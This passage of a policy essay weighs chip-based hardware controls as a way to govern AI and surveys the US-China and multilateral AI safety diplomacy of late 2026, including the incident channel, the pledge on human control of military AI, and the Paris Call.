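Even if chip making stays concentrated, controlling it could become a less useful way to govern AI. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance, and better methods for distributed training let them use chips in separate locations. Belfield acknowledges that such advances would greatly weaken the case for his proposals.

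Experts disagree about whether anyone could build the hardware in time. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility". This disagreement is a good reason to fund prototypes now, since they are cheap compared with a data centre and would show which experts are right, but it does not justify making the controls compulsory. Ansari warns that laws requiring mechanisms that do not yet exist would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility.

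Haste would also make the political problem worse. If the United States used its control of the supply chain to impose hardware controls on everyone, it would confirm the fears of buyers who suspect that the chips contain an off-switch. If chip making spread to more countries, the United States would have less leverage, but it would be easier to build a system that required signatures from independent makers in several countries. China would be more likely to trust a device if a Chinese company had made part of it.

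### Diplomacy in late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Either country can use such a channel to send a warning, but the other has to decide whether to believe it.

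Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks.

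The two leaders had chosen one of the hardest promises to verify, because a data centre's records cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it without reading it. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. Hardware could help with AI chips and export controls, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders left their differences on both unresolved.

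Other efforts involved more countries but had less force. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That oversight could one day include chip inspections, but the request does not bind any state.

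None of these initiatives, as described in news reports, includes attestation, a shared register of chips or data centre inspections. The US Chip Security Act was the measure closest to becoming binding, and it would give the countries that bought American chips no vote on the rules.
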